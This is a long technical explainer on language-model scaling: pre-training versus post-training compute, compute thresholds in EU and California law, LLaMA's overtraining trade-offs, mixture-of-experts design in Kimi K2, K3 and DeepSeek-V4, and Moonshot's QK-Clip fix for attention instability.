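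Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance, though the factor is rough and varies between tests. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched by one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Post-training was such a small part of the total that a developer could also triple it for very little money.

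That advantage was temporary. Epoch AI expected repeated tripling to make post-training a large part of the compute budget within about a year, after which further growth would require more total compute. It therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

Events in 2026 mostly supported the defenders of pre-training. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI industry, reported that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and had improved its models through post-training alone for 18 months. It attributed this to pre-training problems that OpenAI had since fixed. Meanwhile, Anthropic, xAI and especially Google had made significant gains from larger pre-training. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it credited "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

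The most direct evidence is a chart of OpenAI's internal pre-training losses, which its chief scientist published on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The chart runs from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an internal model, all tested on held-out code. Pachocki argues that progress in AI rests mainly on better prediction of text, and that other methods largely make use of the intelligence this produces. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as confirmation that the loss has kept falling.

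However, the chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would have preferred to see it plotted against training compute. Better data or a better design can lower the loss without an increase in scale. The chart therefore refutes the claim that pre-training had hit a wall, but it can't show whether each tenfold increase in compute still brings the return that OpenAI's own scaling law predicted. The sceptics of 2025 were right that a bigger base model was a poor use of additional money at the time, but wrong to treat this as a permanent limit.

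### Most research compute goes to experiments

The fitting runs in the worked example cost a tiny fraction of the final one, but laboratories spend far more on research than on training the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared these two kinds of spending for OpenAI and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed their research compute spending.

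| Developer | Period | Research compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP behind each released model and converted them to dollars using assumed chip prices and speeds. MiniMax's result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent.

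The rest of the money pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic training text, basic research and models the companies never release, so only part of it goes to fitting scaling laws. Denain and Wu measured spending, not operations. Experiments keep chips less busy than a long final run does, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

A competitor that learns which ideas worked can skip much of this cost, so companies behind the leaders should devote a larger share of their budgets to final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally.

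### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers also chose training compute as a threshold for regulation, because they needed a number they could apply to a model before knowing what it could do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then assess and reduce that risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

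Parameter count would have been a poor choice because a mixture-of-experts model can have a trillion parameters but use little training compute, and the leading developers no longer publish their counts. Stanford HAI (2026) found that reported counts had stayed near a trillion for three years while training compute, which outsiders can estimate, continued to rise. Developers also set their compute budget before a run starts, so they know in advance whether a rule based on compute will apply.

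The main objection to compute thresholds is that a fixed amount of compute doesn't correspond to a fixed level of ability or danger. As compute budgets grow, more and more ordinary models exceed the threshold. Grok 4, trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, used 50 times the European threshold and five times California's. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the European Commission had not committed to one by April 2026.

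Better training methods cause the opposite problem, because capable models can stay below the European compute threshold. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a scaling law fitted to the company's own runs of 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Using about half of GPT-3's compute, Magic matched the loss of the base model of DeepSeek-V4 Pro, a leading open model trained with about 50 times as much compute. The saving depended on the text, and was 48-fold on private code and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. Magic's largest run used a tenth of the threshold compute and produced a model that beat every open base model Magic tested.

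Compute is also harder to count than the laws imply. Epoch AI asks whether the total for a small model trained on text written by a large one should include the compute that went into the large one. When a developer discloses nothing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from a model's test scores. A regulator who used such an estimate to judge a model's abilities would be relying on a figure derived from those same abilities.

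Pachocki proposes comparing developers by their models' loss on held-out text, and using the comparison to inform shared safety standards. Loss would at least reflect better methods as well as larger budgets. But Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that two models with the same loss have the same abilities only if they trained on the same data, and competing developers use different data.

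## LLaMA and Llama 3: trillions of tokens for smaller models

LLaMA is a family of language models that Meta first released in February 2023. The largest model in that release has 65 billion parameters, little more than a third as many as GPT-3. Over the next 17 months, Meta increased the family's training text from 1 trillion tokens to more than 15 trillion. It trained the small models far past the compute-optimal point because small models are cheaper to run.

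### The first trillion tokens

By August 2006, Google had processed just over a trillion words (1,024,908,267,229) from public web pages for its n-gram models. These models contain no neural network and predict the next word from how often short sequences of words occur. Franz and Brants (2006) announced the total in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* and said Google would publish the counts for sequences of up to five words. In their sample, "serve as the initial" occurs 5,331 times and "serve as the inspiration" 1,390 times, so a model built on these counts would rate "initial" almost four times as likely as "inspiration" after "serve as the".

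A year later, *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described models trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. The models held up to 300 billion n-grams, more than the number of parameters in GPT-3. Google could train them in 2007 because counting a sequence takes almost no arithmetic, whereas GPT-3 needed about a trillion operations for each training token.

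Neural networks passed a trillion tokens in 2019 by repeating small collections of text. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, and Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, published their models a month apart. Both trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 8,192 sequences, each 512 tokens long (*RoBERTa* rounds the batch to 8,000, and *MosaicBERT* (2023) gives the exact number):

500,000 × 8,192 × 512 ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

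XLNet's collection had only 32.9 billion tokens, so training went through it about 64 times. RoBERTa had 160 gigabytes of text, which is 32 to 40 billion tokens at four to five bytes per token, and training went through it 50 to 65 times.

These models also learned less from each token than GPT-3 did. RoBERTa's training hid 15 percent of the tokens in a passage and scored the model only on those, so 2.1 trillion tokens gave it about 315 billion predictions. GPT-3 predicted every token, so it got about as many predictions from 300 billion tokens.

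| System | Year | Tokens processed | Unique tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's n-gram counts | 2006 | 1.0 trillion | 1.0 trillion |
| Google's translation models | 2007 | Up to 2 trillion | Up to 2 trillion |
| XLNet | 2019 | 2.1 trillion | 33 billion |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | 2.1 trillion | 32 to 40 billion (estimate) |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 trillion | More than 1.1 trillion (estimate) |
| LLaMA, two largest models | 2023 | 1.4 trillion | 1.2 trillion (estimate) |

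The Chinchilla figure is cautious. DeepMind's training run went through its web pages 1.24 times and most of its other sources less than once. Even if it had repeated every source 1.24 times, it would still have used 1.1 trillion unique tokens. The LLaMA figure is calculated from each source's share of the training data and its number of epochs, both of which Meta published. Wikipedia and books were the only sources Meta used about twice.

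XLNet was therefore the first of these neural networks to process a trillion tokens, and Chinchilla was the first to do so with mostly unrepeated text, more than 15 years after Google's word counts.

### Why a smaller model can be worth the extra training

The Chinchilla law gives the model size and number of training tokens that minimize loss for a given training budget. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) objected that this ignores the cost of running the finished model. They argued that the best model for serving many users is the cheapest to run at the required quality, even if another would be cheaper to train. Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters, but the LLaMA team's 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion.

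LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of the parameters, and it could run on a single graphics card. By the 6ND rule, it took a quarter of GPT-3's training compute, so part of its advantage came from GPT-3's poor split between parameters and tokens. LLaMA-65B beat Chinchilla on all but one of the common-sense tests with scores for both models. It was several points behind on the MMLU exam questions, which Touvron and colleagues thought might be because Meta had trained it on far fewer books and academic papers.

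To see when a smaller model is the better choice, suppose a developer can train either of two models to the same loss. The figures below use the Chinchilla formula with the constants in Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. The larger model is compute-optimal by this formula, and the smaller one needs about twice as much training text to reach the same loss.

| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
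|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 577 billion | 1.24 trillion |
| Predicted loss | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Training compute (6ND) | 4.5 × 10²² FLOP | 5.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| Compute per served token (2N) | 26 billion FLOP | 14 billion FLOP |
| Total after 0.6 trillion served tokens | 6.0 × 10²² FLOP | 6.0 × 10²² FLOP |
| Total after 2 trillion served tokens | 9.7 × 10²² FLOP | 8.0 × 10²² FLOP |

A served token is one that the finished model reads or writes for a user. The smaller model costs an extra 7 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and saves 12 billion on every served token, so the two totals meet at:

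(7.1 × 10²¹) / (1.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.6 trillion served tokens

That is about 2 billion requests at 285 tokens each, an average that Sardana and colleagues take from real chat data. A service with 10 million requests a day would reach that number in seven months. After 2 trillion tokens, the smaller model has saved 17 percent of the total.

The break-even point depends on the constants. With Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, the compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model trains on 260 billion tokens, and the smaller model needs about 580 billion to match it. The two models' total compute for training and serving is then equal at roughly 330 billion served tokens. With either set of constants, the smaller model uses less compute overall once it has served about as many tokens as the larger one trained on, or slightly more.

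A developer can't shrink the model indefinitely. A 3.9-billion-parameter model would need about 4 trillion tokens to reach the same loss, and twice the training compute of the 13-billion-parameter model. According to the formula, no amount of text would be enough for a model below about 1.3 billion parameters.

### Finding the cheapest size

Sardana and colleagues turned this trade-off into a general calculation. The developer fixes the loss and the expected number of served tokens, and then looks for the model size and training length that minimise:

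6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (served tokens)

If a model will serve no tokens, the Chinchilla law gives the model size and amount of training text that use the least compute. Otherwise there is no general formula, so a computer has to search for the best combination. If a model must match the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and serve 10 trillion tokens, the search gives 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times as much training text, which saves 28 percent of the total compute.

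The case for small models is stronger when measured in dollars than in compute. A model has to write its answer one token at a time, which uses chips inefficiently. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50 percent of their peak speed in training but only 1 percent when writing answers. For 2 trillion served tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model needs only 1.3 percent more compute than the equally good model that uses the least compute, but it costs 36 percent more than the equally good model that costs the least. For 10 trillion served tokens, the cheapest model of that quality has 21.5 billion parameters and trains on 27 trillion tokens, which cuts the total cost from $51.5 million to $23.8 million.

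The 1 percent figure is probably too pessimistic for a busy service, which can process many users' requests together. The method also requires a developer to guess demand before training starts, and it assumes that two models with equal loss will get equal use. Sardana and colleagues point out that the smaller model may get more because it answers faster.

An open model complicates the calculation further, because Meta pays to train it and anyone who downloads it pays to run it. Meta's spending on overtraining therefore partly subsidizes users by making the model cheaper to run.

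### From 1 trillion tokens to 36 trillion

| Model | Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 150 |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 |
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 7 billion | 2.0 trillion | 290 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
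| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |

The largest model in each generation stayed fairly close to the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, while the smallest far exceeded it. Meta collected enough text for the largest model and then trained the others on about the same amount. This added little compute, since Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, only 2 percent of what the 405-billion-parameter model used.

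In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) chose to train on 2 trillion tokens as a good trade-off between performance and cost, and saw no sign that any of the models had stopped improving. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives the figure as 1.8 trillion. The lower figure may exclude repeated tokens, since Meta sampled the most factual sources more heavily, but neither paper explains the difference.

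Meta also changed the tokenizer for Llama 3, which raised the average length of a token in English from 3.17 to 3.94 characters. As a result, the amount of text grew about ninefold, more than the token count did.

Meta (2024) put the Chinchilla-optimal amount of training data for the 8-billion-parameter model at about 200 billion tokens, but reported that the model was still improving steadily at 15 trillion, 75 times as many. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal model with the same loss would have about 34 billion parameters and 640 billion training tokens. Training Llama 3 8B took more than five times as much compute as training that model would, but running it takes less than a quarter as much per token. The savings from running the smaller model would offset the extra training after about 11 trillion served tokens, or sooner if running a model costs more per operation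 than training it.

Llama 3.1 8B, an update Meta released in July 2024, scored 69.4 on MMLU after fine-tuning, about the same as the 68.9 that the Llama 2 70B base model scored a year earlier. More tokens can explain only part of the improvement, because Meta had also quadrupled the amount of code in the training data and used Llama 2 to train the classifiers that selected good text.

### Meta's own scaling law

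Meta fitted a scaling law to choose the size of its largest model. It applied DeepMind's fixed-budget method to models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. The best number of training tokens grew as C^0.53, where C is the compute budget. For the full budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the law gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

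The recommended ratio, 41 tokens per parameter, is twice the Chinchilla rule of thumb. Some of the difference comes from the exponent. If tokens grow as C^0.53, parameters grow as C^0.47, so the ratio rises with compute. Given a ratio of 41 at Llama 3's compute budget, these exponents imply a ratio of about 25 at 10²² FLOP, not far from Chinchilla's.

The full run used 3,800 times the compute of the largest experiments, so a small error in the exponent would have considerably changed the recommended model size and token count. With an exponent of 0.50 and the same result at 10²² FLOP, the law would have given about 510 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens. Meta wasn't very worried about this, because the loss curves became flatter around their minimums as compute budgets grew. Using 405 billion parameters instead of 510 billion probably made little difference to the loss.

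Meta also forecast test scores in two steps. It first fitted a line relating training compute to the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, using only the small models. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that probability to accuracy, adding the Llama 2 models to cover higher scores. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* shows the forecast for this test alone, so its accuracy on others is harder to judge.

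Other developers used even more data. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. The flagship is a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, so it was trained on about 1,600 tokens per active parameter. Alibaba also trained the smallest Qwen3 model, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, on more than 30 trillion tokens, or over 50,000 per parameter.

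### Predicting the loss of overtrained models

The Chinchilla experiments included few runs with more than about 100 tokens per parameter, so a developer planning a run with 1,900 could not assume that the law would hold. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested this by training 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They used 5 to 640 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text.

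If parameters and tokens have equal exponents, the Chinchilla formula can be rewritten in terms of compute, C, and tokens per parameter, M:

loss = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

Here η is half of the usual exponent. For any fixed ratio M, the part of the loss above the floor E is a power law in compute. Changing M changes the constant in front but not the exponent, so the lines for different ratios should be parallel on a logarithmic chart, and the measured lines were parallel.

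A given degree of overtraining therefore carries the same relative penalty at every scale. If η is 0.175, roughly what the refitted Chinchilla constants imply, a model trained at 32 times the best ratio needs 2.7 times the compute to match a compute-optimal model's loss, but it has less than a third of the parameters.

Gadre and colleagues then fitted the formula to five small models and accurately predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, a run that took 300 times as much compute as the five small ones combined. They also used a slightly larger set of models to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tests, and were correct to within one percentage point. However, that model was compute-optimal, and they found individual tests much harder to predict than the average.

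Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, the smallest of which, with 150 million parameters, was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter. This counts against an earlier suggestion that a model below about 30 percent of the compute-optimal size can never catch up with a compute-optimal one. But a formula fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated how much further text would help, and no version of the formula fitted the smallest model's longest runs well.

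The two studies can be reconciled. Gadre and colleagues included a model with 320 tokens per parameter in their fit and made predictions for up to 640, while the errors in the other study came from extrapolating from runs with ordinary ratios to much higher ones. A developer who wants to overtrain heavily should therefore include some heavily overtrained small models in the fit. For the same reason, a small model may need more text than the Chinchilla formula predicts, so the break-even calculations above are probably too favourable to small models.

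### Overtrained models can be harder to fine-tune

Loss measures only the result of pre-training, but most users get a model that the developer has trained further to follow instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pre-training. After the same instruction training, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2 percent worse on several standard tests than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the model becoming more sensitive as pre-training goes on, so that the same change to its parameters does more damage to what it has learned.

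Llama 3 8B was trained on 1,900 tokens per parameter, not far below the range where OLMo-1B got worse. It still did very well after fine-tuning, but Meta didn't publish a version trained on fewer tokens, so it is unknown whether one would have done better.

### Did frontier models shrink after GPT-4?

The same economics affected the leading closed models, which had previously grown larger with each generation. In December 2024 Epoch AI estimated from prices and speeds that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, compared with the reported 1.8 trillion for GPT-4.

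Epoch AI gave several reasons for the move to smaller models. Demand had grown so much that running models had become a large part of the cost, and the Chinchilla law had led developers to put more of their compute into training text and less into parameters. Developers could also use a large model to train a smaller one, as Meta did when it used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve its two smaller models. Finally, reasoning models generate many more tokens per answer, which makes a small model even more attractive.

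The sizes of the closed models are unconfirmed, but Llama 3.1 405B is a documented example of the same move to smaller models. It equalled or beat a January 2024 version of GPT-4 on 15 of the 16 tests that Meta reported, with less than a quarter of GPT-4's reported total parameters. Going by these figures, however, it took no less compute to run, because it is dense and uses all 405 billion parameters for each token, while GPT-4 reportedly used only about 280 billion.

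The decline in total parameters has since reversed. GPT-4.5 was probably much larger than GPT-4, and the largest open model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. But open models have not returned to their earlier peak in active parameters. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion per token, about a quarter as many as Llama 3.1 405B, so it keeps most of the savings that made small models attractive. No published counts show whether the same is true of the leading closed models.

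## Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3: open models above a trillion parameters

Two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, make the largest current open models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Moonshot released Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, in July 2025. DeepSeek released the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3, which is larger than both, in July 2026. All three are mixture-of-experts models.

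The figures below come from Kimi Team (the name Moonshot's researchers publish under), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Kimi K3*. The compute estimates are 6 × active parameters × tokens.

| | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Active parameters | 32.6 billion | 49 billion | 104.2 billion |
| Active share | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
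| Training tokens | 15.5 trillion | 33 trillion | Undisclosed |
| Tokens per active parameter | 475 | 673 | Unknown |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Unknown |

Moonshot's model card lists K3's layers, widths and experts but not the number of training tokens, and NVIDIA (2026), which hosts the model, describes the size of its text training data as undisclosed. Training K3 took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if Moonshot used as many tokens as it did for K2, or 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it used as many as DeepSeek did.

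By the 6ND rule, V4-Pro's training compute is just below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. The rule leaves out post-training and some of the attention computation, so the real total could easily be above the threshold. K3 would exceed the threshold if it were pre-trained on more than 16 trillion tokens.

### Why a trillion parameters became affordable

DeepMind projected in 2022 that training a compute-optimal dense model with a trillion parameters would take 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. K2 used 42 times less compute, because it uses 31 times fewer parameters on each token than the dense model would and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens instead of 21.2 trillion, a further factor of 1.4. V4-Pro used 13 times less compute than the projection, although it trained on more tokens than the dense model would have needed.

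By the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, K2's training compute would have been enough to train a dense model with about 160 billion parameters on 3.2 trillion tokens. Moonshot used that compute to train a network with far more parameters, very few of which are active for each token, on almost five times as much text.

K2 would match the dense trillion-parameter model only if its experts made each operation as useful as 42 operations in a dense model. Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated a factor of more than 40 for very large runs, which would make the two models roughly equal, but Moonshot's own measurements suggest a smaller benefit.

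### Scaling laws with experts

The Chinchilla formula has one parameter count, so it can't say how many experts a model should have or how large they should be. Krajewski and colleagues extended it in 2024 with a variable for the size of the experts:

loss = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1 / G^0.58) / N^0.115 + 30.8 / D^0.147

N is the total number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. G, the granularity, is the number of small experts that replace one full-size expert. If G is 8, each expert is an eighth as large and each token goes to eight times as many of them, so the amount of arithmetic in the experts stays the same, but the router has more combinations to choose from.

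Raising G from 1 to 8 lowers the middle term by about 7 percent, as much as nearly doubling the total number of parameters would. Going from 8 to 16 lowers it by only another 1 percent. A larger G also requires a larger router and more traffic between chips, so the best value is finite, though it rises with the compute budget. By the formula, the best experts are much smaller than an ordinary feed-forward network, and smaller still for bigger runs.

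Developers have followed this advice. Each expert in Switch-C had an inner width of 6,144, about three times the model's width. K2's experts have an inner width of 2,048, less than a third of the model's width. Each token uses eight of them plus one expert that all tokens share.

The formula still assumes a fixed ratio of total to active expert parameters. Researchers at Apple let that ratio vary in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025). For a fixed training budget, they found that the loss kept falling as models became sparser, with more parameters in total and fewer active. When they also fixed the total, as a developer with limited memory would have to, the loss was lowest at a particular level of sparsity, which rose with the size of the model. But at the same loss, sparser models did worse on reading comprehension, a weakness similar to the one Switch-XXL had shown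 on SuperGLUE.

Kimi Team ran its own experiments before choosing K2's design. It defined sparsity as the total number of experts divided by the number each token uses, and varied the total while keeping eight experts active. The second column below gives the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.5, relative to the chosen design. The last column applies each number of experts to a model with K2's dimensions.

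| Sparsity | Compute for the same loss | Experts per layer | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.69 | 64 | 0.2 trillion |
| 16 | 1.39 | 128 | 0.35 trillion |
| 32 | 1.15 | 256 | 0.7 trillion |
| 48 (K2) | 1 | 384 | 1.0 trillion |

These results fit a simple power law quite well:

compute for a given loss ∝ sparsity^(−0.29)

Each doubling of the number of experts saves about 18 percent of the compute, and this saving shows no sign of shrinking, but each doubling adds twice as many parameters as the one before. Going from 256 experts to 384 added about 340 billion parameters and saved 13 percent of the compute. By this power law, another 128 experts would have added as many parameters again and saved about 8 percent. Moonshot also tested a sparsity of 64, which lowered the loss further, but stopped at 48 because of the growing burden on its hardware and software.

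If the same power law held down to a sparsity of 1, which is a dense model, K2's experts would have cut training compute only by a factor of three, far less than 42. The true factor could be larger, because a sparsity of 1 is well outside the range of the experiments. The experiments also used roughly 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, thousands of times less than K2's training run, and nobody has trained a dense trillion-parameter model that could settle the question.

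DeepSeek's two V4 models suggest what the extra parameters are useful for. V4-Flash, the smaller one, has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and trained on 32 trillion tokens, nearly as many as V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash scores lower on tests of knowledge because of its smaller size, but comes close to V4-Pro on reasoning problems when it is allowed to write out more intermediate steps. This resembles the results for the Switch models, whose experts seemed mainly to store facts. V4-Pro also has almost four times as many active parameters, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity.

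### What limits the number of experts

Memory is the most obvious limit. During training, each of K2's trillion parameters takes 2 bytes, and the running total of changes to be made to it takes another 4, for about 6 terabytes in all. Moonshot divided this among 256 of Nvidia's H800 chips. With the optimizer's records included, each chip held about 30 gigabytes, and the intermediate results of the calculation did not fit in the remaining memory. Moonshot had the chips recalculate some of these results when needed, stored others at lower precision and moved the rest to the machines' ordinary memory.

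Running the finished model also takes a lot of memory. K3 stores its experts' parameters in 4 bits each, so the whole model takes up around 1.4 terabytes. In *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) found that K3 did not fit on a single server with Nvidia's B200 chips. It did fit on one with the newer B300 chips, with space left to store the intermediate results for 3.25 million tokens of text, but that was too little for a busy service. In a test on recorded programming sessions, where the typical request came with 142,000 tokens of text, output stopped rising beyond eight simultaneous sessions, as the server kept discarding stored results and recalculating them. Chen and colleagues recommend systems with at least 64 chips.

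With the experts on different chips, the system has to send every token's list of numbers to the chips that hold its experts and bring the results back. The traffic per token is proportional to the number of experts used times the length of the list:

K2: 8 experts × 7,168 numbers = 57,344

K3: 16 experts × 3,584 numbers = 57,344

K3 uses a technique called LatentMoE, which compresses each list to half its length before sending it and expands the combined result afterwards. Chen and colleagues suggest that Moonshot chose these dimensions to double the number of experts per token without increasing the traffic.

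A chip can hide the time spent on communication by calculating something else meanwhile, provided it has enough to calculate. Chen and colleagues derive a ratio for this:

communication time / computation time ≈ (P × F) / (6 × m × B)

P is the number of bytes used to send each value, F the chip's computing speed, B the network's speed and m the inner width of an expert. The number of experts cancels out because using more of them increases communication and computation in the same proportion. Faster chips make the ratio worse, and wider experts improve it. K3 and V4-Pro both use an inner width of 3,072, which makes the ratio a third lower than it would be with K2's 2,048. This conflicts with Krajewski and colleagues' recommendation to make experts smaller, because their formula counts arithmetic but not the time chips spend waiting for data.

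Uneven use of the experts wastes time as well. All the chips have to finish a layer before any can go on, so the others wait for the chip with the most popular experts. That chip can also run out of memory. Kimi Team recalculated some results during training instead of storing them, partly to prevent crashes from uneven use in the early stages.

Switch Transformer had discouraged uneven use of experts with a penalty added to the loss, but a strong penalty reduces accuracy. *DeepSeek-V4* mainly uses a different method. It adds a correction to each expert's router score when choosing experts, and adjusts the correction during training according to how many tokens that expert has received. It keeps a slight penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single passage. In the first few layers, DeepSeek replaced the learned router with a fixed rule that assigns experts by the token's number in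 the vocabulary, one of the three methods DeepMind had tested in 2022.

K3 avoids having to tune the size of each correction step by calculating it from the batch, a method Moonshot calls Quantile Balancing. With 16 of 896 experts used per token, each expert should receive one token in 56. Suppose an expert's score is high enough to be chosen for one token in 30. The system measures how far the expert's score lies above or below the cut-off for every token in the batch, finds the margin that only one token in 56 exceeds, and lowers the expert's scores by that amount for the next batch. Some imbalance remains because the next batch contains different text, so *Kimi K3* also describes keeping room on the chips for spare copies of busy experts and dividing the tokens so that every chip processes exactly the same number.

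Expert sparsity reduces the number of parameters used per token, but *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) points out that it doesn't shorten the text a model has to keep track of. In K2, with an input of 128,000 tokens, doubling the number of attention heads (the parallel units that relate tokens to one another) from 64 to 128 would have increased the arithmetic by 83 percent. If attention's arithmetic rises in proportion to the number of heads, it already accounts for about five sixths of the total at that length. Kimi Team found that doubling the heads improved loss by only 0.5 to 1.2 percent, so it chose 64, half as many as in DeepSeek-V3, on which it based K2's design. SK Telecom later chose 64 for A.X K2, citing Moonshot's results.

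The two 2026 models, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, changed how attention works. V4-Pro compresses what it stores about earlier tokens, so for a million-token input it does 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and stores 10 percent as much, even though it has more active parameters. In K3, 69 of the 93 layers update a fixed-size memory as they process the input, and only the other 24 attend to every earlier token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* calculates that these 24 layers store about 23 gigabytes for a million tokens, a thirteenth of what the dense Llama 3.1 70B would need.

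### How Kimi K2 avoided loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss during training. Some pass on their own, but others ruin the model, and the developer has to go back to a saved copy and repeat the work. Spikes had been a problem in earlier mixture-of-experts models, and Google never trained Switch-XXL for as long as planned. Kimi Team published K2's loss curve without smoothing, and it shows no spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens.

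Moonshot had particular reason to expect unstable training because it used a new optimizer, Muon. Most developers had used AdamW, which scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon treats each matrix of parameters as a whole and evens out the proposed change so that a few directions don't dominate it. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, Muon reached a clearly lower loss than AdamW with the same model size, data and compute. But it made attention more likely to become unstable.

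Each attention head uses one matrix to turn a token into a query and another to turn it into a key. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score, and the scores determine how much weight each earlier token receives. If the values in the two matrices keep growing, so do the scores. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, the highest scores soon passed 1,000. At that level a head can put nearly all its weight on a single token, and a small change in the parameters can shift that weight to another token.

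Two existing remedies did not suit K2. One limits the scores after the multiplication, so the matrices can keep growing. The other rescales every query and key, which K2 cannot do because its form of attention saves memory by never writing out the full keys when the finished model runs.

Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the matrices. After each training step, the software checks the highest score that each head has produced. If it is above 100, the software multiplies the head's query and key matrices by:

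√(100 / highest score)

For a head with a highest score of 400, the factor is 0.5. Both matrices shrink by half, so the same pair of tokens would now score 100. Heads with lower scores are not changed, which matters because only a few heads had the problem. Some of K2's key parameters are shared by all heads. The software does not change these, and instead shrinks the matching part of the query by the full factor, which is 0.25 in this example.

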